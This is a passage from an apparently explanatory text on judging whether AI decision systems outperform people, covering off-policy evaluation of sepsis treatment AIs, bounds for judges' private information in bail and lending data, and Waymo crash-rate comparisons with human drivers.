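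The researchers also fitted a simple decision tree to the data. As they raised the scoring penalties for imposing cash bail and for imposing it unnecessarily, the tree's score fell much less than the judges'. Part of this advantage arises because the researchers chose the best tree for each set of penalties, while the judges' decisions stayed the same.

### Sepsis and long sequences of decisions

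A bail judge in Utah made one decision per file, but a doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to adjust the treatment every few hours. Whether the patient survives depends on the whole series of choices. The best-known attempt to evaluate an AI on such a series is Komorowski, Celi and colleagues' (2018) study of the "AI Clinician", *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

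The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. They then used the records of 17,083 admissions to estimate which of 25 dose combinations gave patients in each state the best chance of survival.

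Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions from other intensive care units. On a scale where survival counts as +100 and death as −100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. A value of v corresponds to a death rate of roughly (100 − v) ÷ 200, so by these estimates the AI would have cut deaths from about 22% to about 8%. This should have made readers suspicious, because the paper notes that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10–15 years had all failed.

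The estimate came from a form of inverse-probability weighting. With a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

w = 1 ÷ [L(a₁ | x₁) × L(a₂ | x₂) × … × L(aₙ | xₙ)].

A patient counts only if the doctors made the AI's choice in every block. If they do so 70% of the time and a stay lasts 13 blocks, about 1% of patients (0.7¹³) receive the AI's treatment throughout, and each has a weight of about 100. With 20 blocks, the share falls below 0.1%.

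Three of the AI Clinician's developers had already helped to document this problem. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar system on sepsis patients from the same database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the treatment it recommended from beginning to end. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

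With so few matches, ordinary weighting produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within that range, but it can hide a lack of overlap.

### Why giving no treatment looked best

Suppose, for example, that a hospital has 800 patients with mild sepsis and 200 with severe sepsis. Doctors leave half of the mild patients untreated, and 5% of mild patients die whether or not they receive treatment. Doctors treat every severe patient, and 40% of them die. The hospital's overall death rate is 12%.

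A policy of never treating anyone matches only the 400 untreated mild patients, so weighted importance sampling estimates its death rate at 5%. The policy appears to prevent more than half of the deaths because the estimate excludes the severe patients.

Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In one of their analyses, never giving either treatment appeared to do better than both the doctors and the AI. The AI Clinician study had the same warning sign. In most of its 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

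Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation effectively left the hardest cases out of the AI's score. If doctors treat a very sick patient who then dies, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the AI's score if the AI would have done something different. They also rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients. In a case they examined closely, the rebuilt system recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. This is weaker evidence against the original system, because the rebuilt one used sicker patients and one-hour time blocks.

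In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers agreed that little can be inferred where the AI and the doctors differ. But they said this was true whichever of them was right, and they saw no sign that the method favoured the AI. They also acknowledged that weighted importance sampling can be biased.

The reply does not make the comparison with doctors valid. The AI can only do better than doctors on patients it would treat differently, and the developers agree that little can be inferred about those cases. An evaluator can learn about them from similar patients whose doctors happened to choose the AI's treatment, but there may be hardly any such patients among the sickest.

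As a second piece of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues had already found a similar pattern when they made this kind of comparison for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the doses that survivors received.

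Sorting patients into a limited number of states also discards some of what doctors know, even if the hospital records all of it. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting systems agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. At most one of several conflicting recommendations can be the best treatment for a patient, so much of what such a system recommends may depend on how the patients happened to be sorted.

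### Later work on sepsis

Newer systems still have this problem. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor, AI Clinician II, scored better than both the doctors and the original on several off-policy measures. Calculating one of these measures required limiting each patient's statistical weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) does not use off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of never treating critical patients could score well. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concludes that reliable benchmarks for these systems "remain elusive".

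More recently, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared an off-policy result with expert opinion in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They evaluated a newer system on 6,928 past patients. Overall, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower (interval for the difference −6.24 to 1.38). This estimate is too uncertain to show that the AI was worse than the doctors for these patients, but the drop from its performance on other patients was statistically significant.

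The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI's recommendation would have resulted in an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation but could reject it chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant.

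So a system that scored better than doctors on average did worse than them on hard cases, at least in the experts' opinion. The experiment used cases chosen for their difficulty and did not measure patients' survival. But it gives a good reason not to delegate complex sepsis decisions on the basis of a favourable average score, and to calculate off-policy estimates separately for the cases where the AI and people are most likely to differ.

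For sepsis treatment, Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do and ensuring that the effective sample size is large enough. This makes the estimate more reliable, but it restricts the evaluation to AI systems that would rarely override doctors.

### When the AI becomes the logging policy

All of these evaluations used records of human decisions. Once an organisation delegates decisions to an AI, the records are of the AI's decisions, and human decision-making becomes the target policy because the evaluator wants to know what would have happened if people had kept deciding.

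| | Before delegation | After delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | People | AI |
| Target policy | AI | People |
| Unconfoundedness | Doubtful if people have private information | Holds if the organisation stores all of the AI's inputs |
| Overlap | Good where people sometimes decide either way | None if the AI always decides identical cases alike |

The organisation can record everything that influenced the AI's decision, which it could never do for a judge. But if the AI jails every defendant with certain features, its records will contain no released defendants of that kind, however many cases it decides.

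Some AI systems, such as language models that sample their answers, may decide identical cases differently. Their records are useful if the organisation can work out how likely each decision was. Otherwise, the organisation has to add randomness on purpose, which machine-learning researchers call exploration.

Suppose a court makes the opposite decision to the AI's in a random 5% of cases. Each opposite decision then has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, the inverse of its probability. If the court instead picked 5% of cases at random and tossed a coin to decide each one, the opposite decision would occur in only 2.5% of cases and would have a weight of 40.

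To study missed court dates, the court only needs to release at random some of the people the AI would jail. It does not need to jail anyone at random, because it already has the outcomes of people the AI releases, and someone in jail cannot miss court. An outcome such as conviction can follow either decision, so studying it would also require jailing some people at random, which would be very hard to justify.

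In the earlier example of a thousand bail cases, the AI jails 270 people, 60 of whom the judges would have released. Releasing a random 5% of the 270 frees about 14 people, including about three of the 60. If one of those three misses court, the estimate for the 60 is 20 missed dates, and if none does, it is zero. The true number in the example is 15, so a thousand cases are too few for a useful estimate. After 100,000 cases, the court would have released about 300 people whom the AI would jail and the judges would release, and could estimate their rate of missed dates with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

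In practice nobody can tell which 60 people the judges would have released, so the evaluator has to use h(x), the model of past human decisions, and give each person released by exploration a weight of h(x) ÷ 0.05. Someone whom judges would have released 70% of the time gets a weight of 14.

Exploration also leads to more missed court dates. If 40% of the people the AI jails would miss court, releasing 14 of them adds between five and six missed dates per thousand cases. That would cancel nearly all of the six-date improvement the AI achieved in the example, although 14 fewer people would be in jail. Exploring at 1% would cut the added missed dates to a fifth, but the weight would rise to 100 and the court would need about five times as many cases for the same precision. A better way to limit missed dates is to exclude defendants whom judges would almost certainly have jailed too. Their weights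 are close to zero, so releasing them adds risk and hardly any information about the human baseline.

Exploration is much less useful for long treatments. If a hospital departs from the AI's dose 5% of the time, the chance that a patient receives three particular departures in a row is at most 1 in 8,000. If a doctor would have treated the patient differently for a whole day, the log would contain almost no cases that match the doctor's choices.

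Even unlimited exploration cannot recover the private information that people would have had. Weighting by h(x), like drawing decisions at random, treats that information as noise. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) makes the same point about doctors, whose real results may be better than the score of a model of their decisions if they know more about a patient than the data show.

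Evaluators cannot estimate from the AI's records how much better people would have done, because nobody was in the courtroom to notice what the file leaves out. They could estimate it with a human holdout, in which people still decide a random share of the cases.

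## Bounding the answer when people knew something the data lack

A human holdout requires people to keep deciding some cases, but many evaluators have only old records. If the people who made those decisions knew things the records leave out, an evaluator cannot calculate a single reliable answer. The evaluator can still calculate a range that must contain the answer, a method economists call partial identification. The width of the range depends on how much the evaluator assumes about what those people knew.

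### How private information misleads the estimate

Take 100 defendants with identical records, half of whom have a relative in the courtroom. Judges notice the relatives, but nobody writes this down.

| | Relative in court | No relative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Released | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Missed court after release | 4 | 4 | 8 (16% of those released) |
| Jailed, but would have missed court | 1 | 16 | 17 (34% of those jailed) |

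An outcome model is fitted only to the released defendants, 16% of whom missed court, so it predicts 16% for the jailed ones too. Weighting also gives an estimate of 16% for all 100 people, because judges released half of them and each released person therefore gets a weight of 2. The true figure is 25%. The right weights would be 1.25 for people with a relative in court and 5 for people without one, but the analyst doesn't know who had a relative there.

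Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express the error for people with the same record as

risk for everyone = risk among the released + share jailed × (risk among the jailed − risk among the released).

Here that is 16% + 0.5 × (34% − 16%) = 25%. The records contain everything in the formula except the risk among the jailed.

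That risk is often higher than it looks, because people usually refuse a case when they expect it to go badly. If the judge has any skill at spotting risk, the jailed defendants are riskier than released defendants with the same record, and an AI that releases them will do worse than the estimate suggests. But this isn't always true. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues estimated that most judges released people who were riskier than average, and so jailed people who were safer than average.

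### Assuming nothing about the missing outcomes

In this version of the thousand bail cases, 18 rather than 15 of the 60 people whom only the judges would release miss court. Anywhere from none to all of the 90 people whom only the AI would release could miss court, so the AI would change the number of missed court dates by between −18 and +72 (90 − 18).

This range needs no assumption about what the judges knew, but more data of the same kind does not narrow it.

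Worst-case bounds can settle the question only when the AI makes few decisions whose results are unknown. If the AI released just 15 people whom judges would jail, the range would be −18 to −3, so the court could be sure of fewer missed dates, but it would also jail 45 more people.

The bounds are usually too wide to be useful. For example, when Angelova and colleagues ignored the random assignment of cases, they could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges had jailed 12% of the people the algorithm recommended for release, so the misconduct rate for that whole group could vary by 12 percentage points, five times the average difference between the judges and the algorithm.

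### Limiting how much hidden facts can matter

In a sensitivity analysis, an evaluator assumes a limit on the effect of judges' private information, instead of assuming that they had none or making no assumption about it.

Say that released defendants with records like those of the 90 missed court 20% of the time. If the judges' private information was worthless, 18 of the 90 would miss court and the AI would exactly break even. A risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Now allow hidden facts to multiply or divide those odds by up to 1.5:

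- The lowest odds are 0.25 ÷ 1.5 = 0.167, a risk of 14.3%. About 13 of the 90 would miss court, so the AI reduces missed dates by about 5.
- The highest odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a risk of 27.3%. About 25 would miss court, so the AI adds about 7.

In a real evaluation, the analyst would apply the limit to each defendant's own estimated risk.

The limit of 1.5 also applies to the judges' decisions. Of two defendants with the same record, one who would miss court has at most 1.5 times the odds of being jailed as one who would appear. The two limits are equivalent because the odds ratio is the same whether we compare the odds of the outcome between decisions or the odds of the decision between outcomes. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity model limits the odds of the decision in this way.

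Other models limit different quantities, so a report should include which quantity is limited. Guerdan and colleagues use the marginal sensitivity model, which compares the odds of release given everything the judge knew with the odds given the record alone. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the outcome directly, because it is hard to reason about how hidden facts influenced past decisions. Under their limit, the risk among refused cases can be at most some multiple of the risk among similar accepted ones. Multiplying or dividing the 20% risk by 1.5 gives a risk of 13.3% to 30%, which changes the range from −5 to +7 missed dates to −6 to +9.

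If judges' hidden reasons never misled them about risk, the jailed defendants are at least as risky as similar released ones. An evaluator who is sure of this can drop the lower half of the range, which leaves the AI's effect between 0 and +7. Given what happened in the mid-Atlantic city, this assumption needs evidence from the court in question.

### Choosing the limit and finding where the verdict flips

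The data can't show whether a limit of 1.5 is generous or strict. One way to judge is to leave out a recorded fact and measure how much the predictions change. If the court in the first example had recorded whether a relative was present, an analyst could predict the jailed defendants' risk with and without that column. The prediction would be 34% with it and 16% without it, so leaving it out changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. An analyst who then set the limit at 1.5 would be assuming that everything still unrecorded matters much less than a relative's presence.

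Repeating this for each recorded fact gives a scale for comparison. If hiding the defendant's history of missed court dates changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2, a limit of 1.5 looks fairly cautious. But the comparison can mislead, because hiding one fact may change little when other recorded facts carry similar information, and a judge's private information may combine many small impressions. Hiding several facts at once is a stricter test, though no comparison with recorded facts can prove that the unrecorded ones are weaker.

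Where a court assigns cases at random, comparing lenient judges with strict ones provides a more direct guide. In the earlier example of two judges, 12% of the people the strict judge released missed court, compared with 21% of the lenient judge's extra releases. If the two groups had the same records, the strict judge's private information would be associated with odds of missing court about 1.9 times as high among the extra releases. We can learn from this comparison about the people on whom the two judges differ, but not about those both would jail.

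Any single limit is debatable, so it helps to report the value at which the verdict changes. The next table shows the change in missed dates for two starting estimates of the 90 people's risk.

| Hidden facts can change the odds by up to | If similar released people miss court 20% of the time | If similar released people miss court 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0 | −9 |
| 1.5 times | −5 to +7 | −12 to −5 |
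| 2.25 times | −9 to +14 | −14 to 0 |
| 4 times | −13 to +27 | −16 to +10 |
| No limit | −18 to +72 | −18 to +72 |

In the last column, the AI reduces missed dates unless hidden facts multiply the odds of a missed date by more than 2.25. This is the flip value because it raises a 10% risk to the break-even risk of 20%. The middle column has no margin, so any useful private information would make the AI worse than the judges on this measure.

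In a real example, Rambachan and colleagues studied 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They were examining the fairness of a credit score, not comparing it with people. They knew about repayment only for the third or so of applications that became loans. Some of the private information was held by the applicants, who might have turned down a loan because another lender had offered them a better one.

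The score's mean squared error was 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. Rambachan and colleagues found that this gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. They call this ratio the "breakdown" level. Someone who knows lending can more easily argue about whether 1.69 is plausible than about whether unrecorded facts matter in general.

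The assumption also affects who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### Bounding the difference instead of each system

The flip value depends on which mistakes count. With 18 missed dates among the 60, the AI breaks even on missed dates if the 90 people have a 20% risk. If unnecessary detentions count equally, and m of the 90 would miss court, then

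AI's errors − judges' errors = (42 + m) − (18 + 90 − m) = 2m − 66.

The 42 are people the AI would jail who would have appeared in court. If 20% of the 90 would miss court, m is 18 and the AI makes 30 fewer errors. If hidden facts change the odds of missing court by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, it makes between 17 and 40 fewer. The AI loses its advantage only if at least 33 of the 90 would miss court, which would require hidden facts to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.3.

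This conclusion depends on bounding the difference directly, so that the 210 people whom both systems would jail cancel out. If their estimated risk is 40% and the same limit of 1.5 applies, bounding each system's errors separately would give a range from 81 fewer to 23 more. The lower end requires the same 210 people to have a 31% risk of missing court when judges jail them and a 50% risk when the AI does, which is impossible.

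Guerdan and colleagues show that this cancellation works with many kinds of assumption, including limits on private information and bounds from random assignment. It helps most when the measure penalizes wrongful refusals heavily. It makes no difference to the share of accepted cases that turn out well, because that share excludes cases both systems refuse.

They tried the method on about 48,000 patient records from a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors who could see an algorithm's risk score had decided whom to enrol. They compared this with letting the algorithm decide alone, measuring how often a decision to leave a patient out was correct. The direct bounds showed the algorithm doing worse for every group examined except White patients under 65. Separate bounds could show this only for patients aged 65 and over.

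The result suggests that removing the doctors would do harm on this measure, if the assumed limit on private information is right. But the records were a synthetic version of real data, released to protect patients' privacy, and Guerdan and colleagues do not present the finding as a conclusive assessment of the programme.

Sometimes one rule beats another whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose judges released 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 60 of those released appeared in court. A rule that jails all 100 does best if the 30 whom judges jailed would all have missed court. Even then, it makes 60 errors, while releasing everyone makes 40.

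*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, first released in June 2026, extends this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. It examines whether an existing rule applied to two groups of people is on the frontier, meaning that no other rule could improve accuracy for either group, or fairness between them, without making one of the other measures worse. Fairness here means that both groups receive the favourable decision at similar rates.

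The test counts the existing rule as right wherever the outcome is missing. If the rule still falls short of the frontier, the paper shows how to construct a single replacement that makes fewer errors for both groups and is at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. The replacement also has the largest accuracy gain that can be guaranteed to both groups without reducing fairness.

The existing rule must depend only on recorded facts, so the test cannot directly compare an AI with a judge who knows facts missing from the file. It could, however, show that a court should replace one algorithm with another. The method also requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of case. So far, the results are purely theoretical.

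### Could anything justify a judge's decisions?

The methods so far do not show whether people used their private information well. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any private information, combined with any reasonable preferences, could explain a person's decisions. If none could, the person must have been misjudging risk.

Assume a judge jails defendants whose risk seems above some threshold. The threshold reflects how bad the judge thinks a missed court date is compared with an unnecessary detention. The threshold may differ between, say, younger and older defendants, so the test compares only people in the same age group.

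Suppose that, within one age group, the judge releases some people with bad records, 45% of whom miss court. The judge also jails some people with good records, at most 25% of whom would have missed court. No single risk threshold fits both choices, because releasing the first group requires a threshold of at least 45% and jailing the second requires one of at most 25%. Private information can't explain the inconsistency, because the judge had already used it to decide whom to release and whom to jail. The judge could have done better by jailing more of the first group and releasing more of the second.

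The 25% ceiling needs a basis, and random assignment can provide one. In the example of two judges with 1,000 similar cases each, the lenient judge released 900 people, 126 of whom missed court, and jailed 100. So if either judge's 1,000 defendants were all released, between 126 and 226 would miss court. Of the defendants the strict judge released, 84 missed court, which leaves between 42 and 142 among the 300 that judge jailed. Their risk is therefore between 14% and 47%. This calculation does not require the judges to rank defendants in the same order.

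Rambachan proves that the test needs two kinds of assumption. If every recorded fact may affect a judge's preferences, the judge can have a different threshold for each kind of defendant, and those preferences could explain any pattern of decisions. If all the jailed defendants might have missed court, perfect private information could explain every detention. Worst-case bounds alone therefore cannot show that a judge misjudged risk.

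In his 2022 draft, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. He sorted defendants into tenths by predicted risk and used the most lenient fifth of judges to set the ceilings. After he corrected for testing many judges at once, at least 20% of the judges failed when their preferences could depend on a defendant's race and age, and at least 32% failed when they could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. A judge who passes may still be making mistakes too small for the test to detect.

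The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that each judge's clearest mistake involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth. Every judge's decisions passed among defendants with medium risk. The share of failing judges rose to at least 64% when the outcome included rearrest as well as missed court dates, although New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court.

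A judge can also fail the test because of preferences that the test does not allow. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data don't include. If some circumstances make defendants more likely to miss court and also make judges more reluctant to jail them, deliberate mercy will look like a mistake about risk. The researchers tried several sets of permitted preferences, but every set used only recorded facts, so they could not rule this out.

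Rambachan's most useful result for a court considering AI is about which decisions to delegate. He simulated an algorithm that took over from judges who had failed the test, but only when predicted risk was very high or very low. He scored it by the worst result that the bounds allowed, counting both missed court dates and detentions. This partial handover did at least as well as the judges however he weighed the two, and up to 20% better. Replacing the same judges completely had mixed effects, and for some weightings it lowered the worst-case score by up to 25%.

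That fall means the evidence for AI overrides is stronger at the extremes of risk than in the middle, at least for these judges. It does not prove that full delegation would do harm, because the worst case for the judges and the worst case for the algorithm can rest on different assumptions about the same jailed defendants. Direct bounds avoid this problem. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so a court there would need to repeat the analysis on newer cases before relying on it.

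## Comparing AI with matched historical populations

All the methods so far start from records of individual human decisions on cases that the AI could also decide. No such records exist for driverless taxis, because nobody else drives the same trip and no file contains the thousands of small choices about speed and position that a trip involves. But police have recorded human crashes for decades, so an evaluator can compare the AI's crash rate with the rate among people who drove in similar conditions.

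This comparison estimates the average of Y(A) − Y(H) over all cases without first finding the disagreement set. It can show whether AI drivers crash less often than people, but not which of the AI's crashes a person would have avoided.

### Making the records comparable

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Define an outcome that appears in both sets of records, such as a crash in which someone gets hurt.
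2. Count exposure, meaning the opportunities for that outcome to occur. For cars this is usually miles driven.
3. Match the human records to the AI's by place, time and type of case.
4. Correct for outcomes that one set of records leaves out.
5. Compare the two rates, with an interval for chance.

A mistake in the first step can hide any real difference. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a calculation by Banerjee and colleagues (2018) in which self-driving cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many crashes per mile as human drivers. The calculation used 42 Californian collision reports from 2014–2016. The technology was immature, but the data for self-driving cars and human drivers also defined a crash differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that California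 required companies to report damage of any amount. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and many don't report even those.

Exposure is also easy to get wrong. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a driverless taxi and a human-driven car adds only one crashed vehicle to the taxi company's count. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its taxis and human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An evaluator who used 1.9 as the human baseline would conclude that an AI with exactly the human crash rate was about 1.8 times as dangerous as people.

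National average crash rates make poor benchmarks. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that they often reflect different driving environments, older vehicles and different definitions of crash severity. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records in the counties where its taxis operate. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, which excludes freeways, and then gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most.

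The comparison cannot match on everything. For example, people crash more often late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. If its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark crash rate is too low and the comparison understates the taxis' advantage. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results don't show how the taxis would compare with human drivers on icy roads.

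### One comparison, adjustment by adjustment

A large reduction would be less convincing if most of it came from corrections to the human data, so the size of the adjustments matters. Using data to July 2024, Waymo (2025) reports a county-wide human rate of 2.97 crashed vehicles per million miles for crashes with any reported injury, or 3.84 after weighting for where the taxis drove.

The rate of 2.97 already includes a correction for unreported crashes. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If police records contain the other 68%, the uncorrected rate is about 2.97 × 0.68 = 2.02. The next table compares each version with Waymo's rate of 0.67, which covers its driving up to June 2026.

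| Human injury crashes | Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo's 0.67 is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| In police records, county-wide | 2.02 | 67% |
| With an allowance for unreported crashes | 2.97 | 77% |
| Also weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | 3.84 | 83% |

The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate by 47%, and the location weighting raises it by another 29%. Together they nearly double it, yet Waymo's rate would be two-thirds lower without either of them. (With an updated benchmark of 3.77, Waymo's published reduction is 82%.)

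The location weighting is easier to defend than the allowance for unreported crashes, because the taxis work in busier areas, where people crash more. The allowance comes from national estimates, and reporting may differ from city to city. If human drivers in these cities reported every injury crash, the 3.77 would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%.

The differences between cities also come mostly from the benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human rates are 1.95 and 6.71. The reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, even though the taxis had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

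By June 2026 the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the benchmark rate, that distance would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes, and the taxis had about 183. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 79% to 85%. About 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were expected and three occurred, a reduction of 95%, with a range of roughly 85% to 99%.

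These ranges account only for chance, not for errors in the under-reporting estimate or the matching, which more miles will not reduce. The count of serious crashes also leaves out cases where Waymo has not yet obtained the police report. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Which crashes the AI avoids

An overall reduction in crashes could hide a type of crash that the AI makes more common. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers, checked for this over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis. It divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which the taxis did significantly worse than human drivers.

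The later data show how uneven the benefit is. The figures below are for injury crashes up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of federal crash reports, found that the driverless car was usually the one hit. In severe rear-end crashes, it struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by the AI could cause people to run into it, although Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. Waymo's figures include crashes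 regardless of fault, so they already count any crashes its taxis provoke this way, provided the taxi itself is hit.

### Insurance claims and independent checks

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records, because a driver can make a claim whether or not the police attended. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% lower.

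The same researchers tested whether Waymo's advantage came from having newer cars. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people in newer cars made roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than the average driver, which is a small difference compared with the gap between either group and Waymo.

The most important independent study, by IIHS, corrected for under-reporting in the opposite way to Waymo. IIHS removed minor incidents from the driverless total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in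 the same places.

That result depends on judgements about what people would report. Jang applied a similar test to the same kind of reports, using a language model to read the descriptions, and found 26.8% reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS data. If Waymo's count were higher by the same proportion, its reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%.

The IIHS results also varied more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco, a 90% reduction, is for injury crashes over a longer period, so both results can be right. Waymo argues that police data in California miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. This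 can't fully explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco, because Los Angeles is in California too.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, and Waymo reports 82%. Because IIHS used its own method, this agreement is better evidence than any of Waymo's intervals, but it applies only to Waymo. The IIHS data also included 70 reportable crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and other operators. Those companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

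### When the same word means different things

Even after these adjustments, a measure can have different meanings for driverless fleets and human drivers. Towing, for example, is a less reliable sign of a serious crash for driverless taxis, because companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the driverless car was usually stationary when it was hit.

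Injury comparisons have a similar problem, because a driverless taxi between trips has no occupants who could be injured. About 52% of the driverless crashes Jang examined involved an empty car. Among severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

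Whether an evaluator should adjust for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. A city that wants fewer injuries benefits from empty cars as much as from careful driving, but a researcher testing whether the AI makes better driving decisions should exclude the effect of empty cars. Waymo responds that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags in its cars go off whether or not anyone is inside. That suggests better driving accounts for most of the reduction.

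Empty trips also affect which measure of exposure to use. Suppose a driverless taxi drives two miles for every mile of human driving it replaces, because it has to travel between passengers. Its injury rate per mile is 18% of the human rate, so its injury rate per mile replaced is 36% of the human rate. The reduction would then be 64% instead of 82%. A human taxi driver also travels between passengers, so this correction applies only when the AI replaces private cars.

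Reporting rules can change in the middle of a comparison. Since June 2025, US companies have not had to report driverless-car crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries, unless only one vehicle was involved or the driverless car hit the other vehicle. No records of human drivers' crashes follow that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its total number of property-damage crashes with theirs. It still compares crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which companies must report as before.

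### Simulating a driver in the same conflict

Local crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They are the right benchmark for whether driverless taxis improve on current human driving, but many people would expect an AI to do better than that average. No crash rate exists for attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

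An evaluator can instead simulate a reference driver. The evaluator reconstructs a dangerous situation, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and calculates whether a modelled driver would have braked or steered in time. Running the AI through the same situation gives a paired comparison that shows where the AI and the modelled driver differ.

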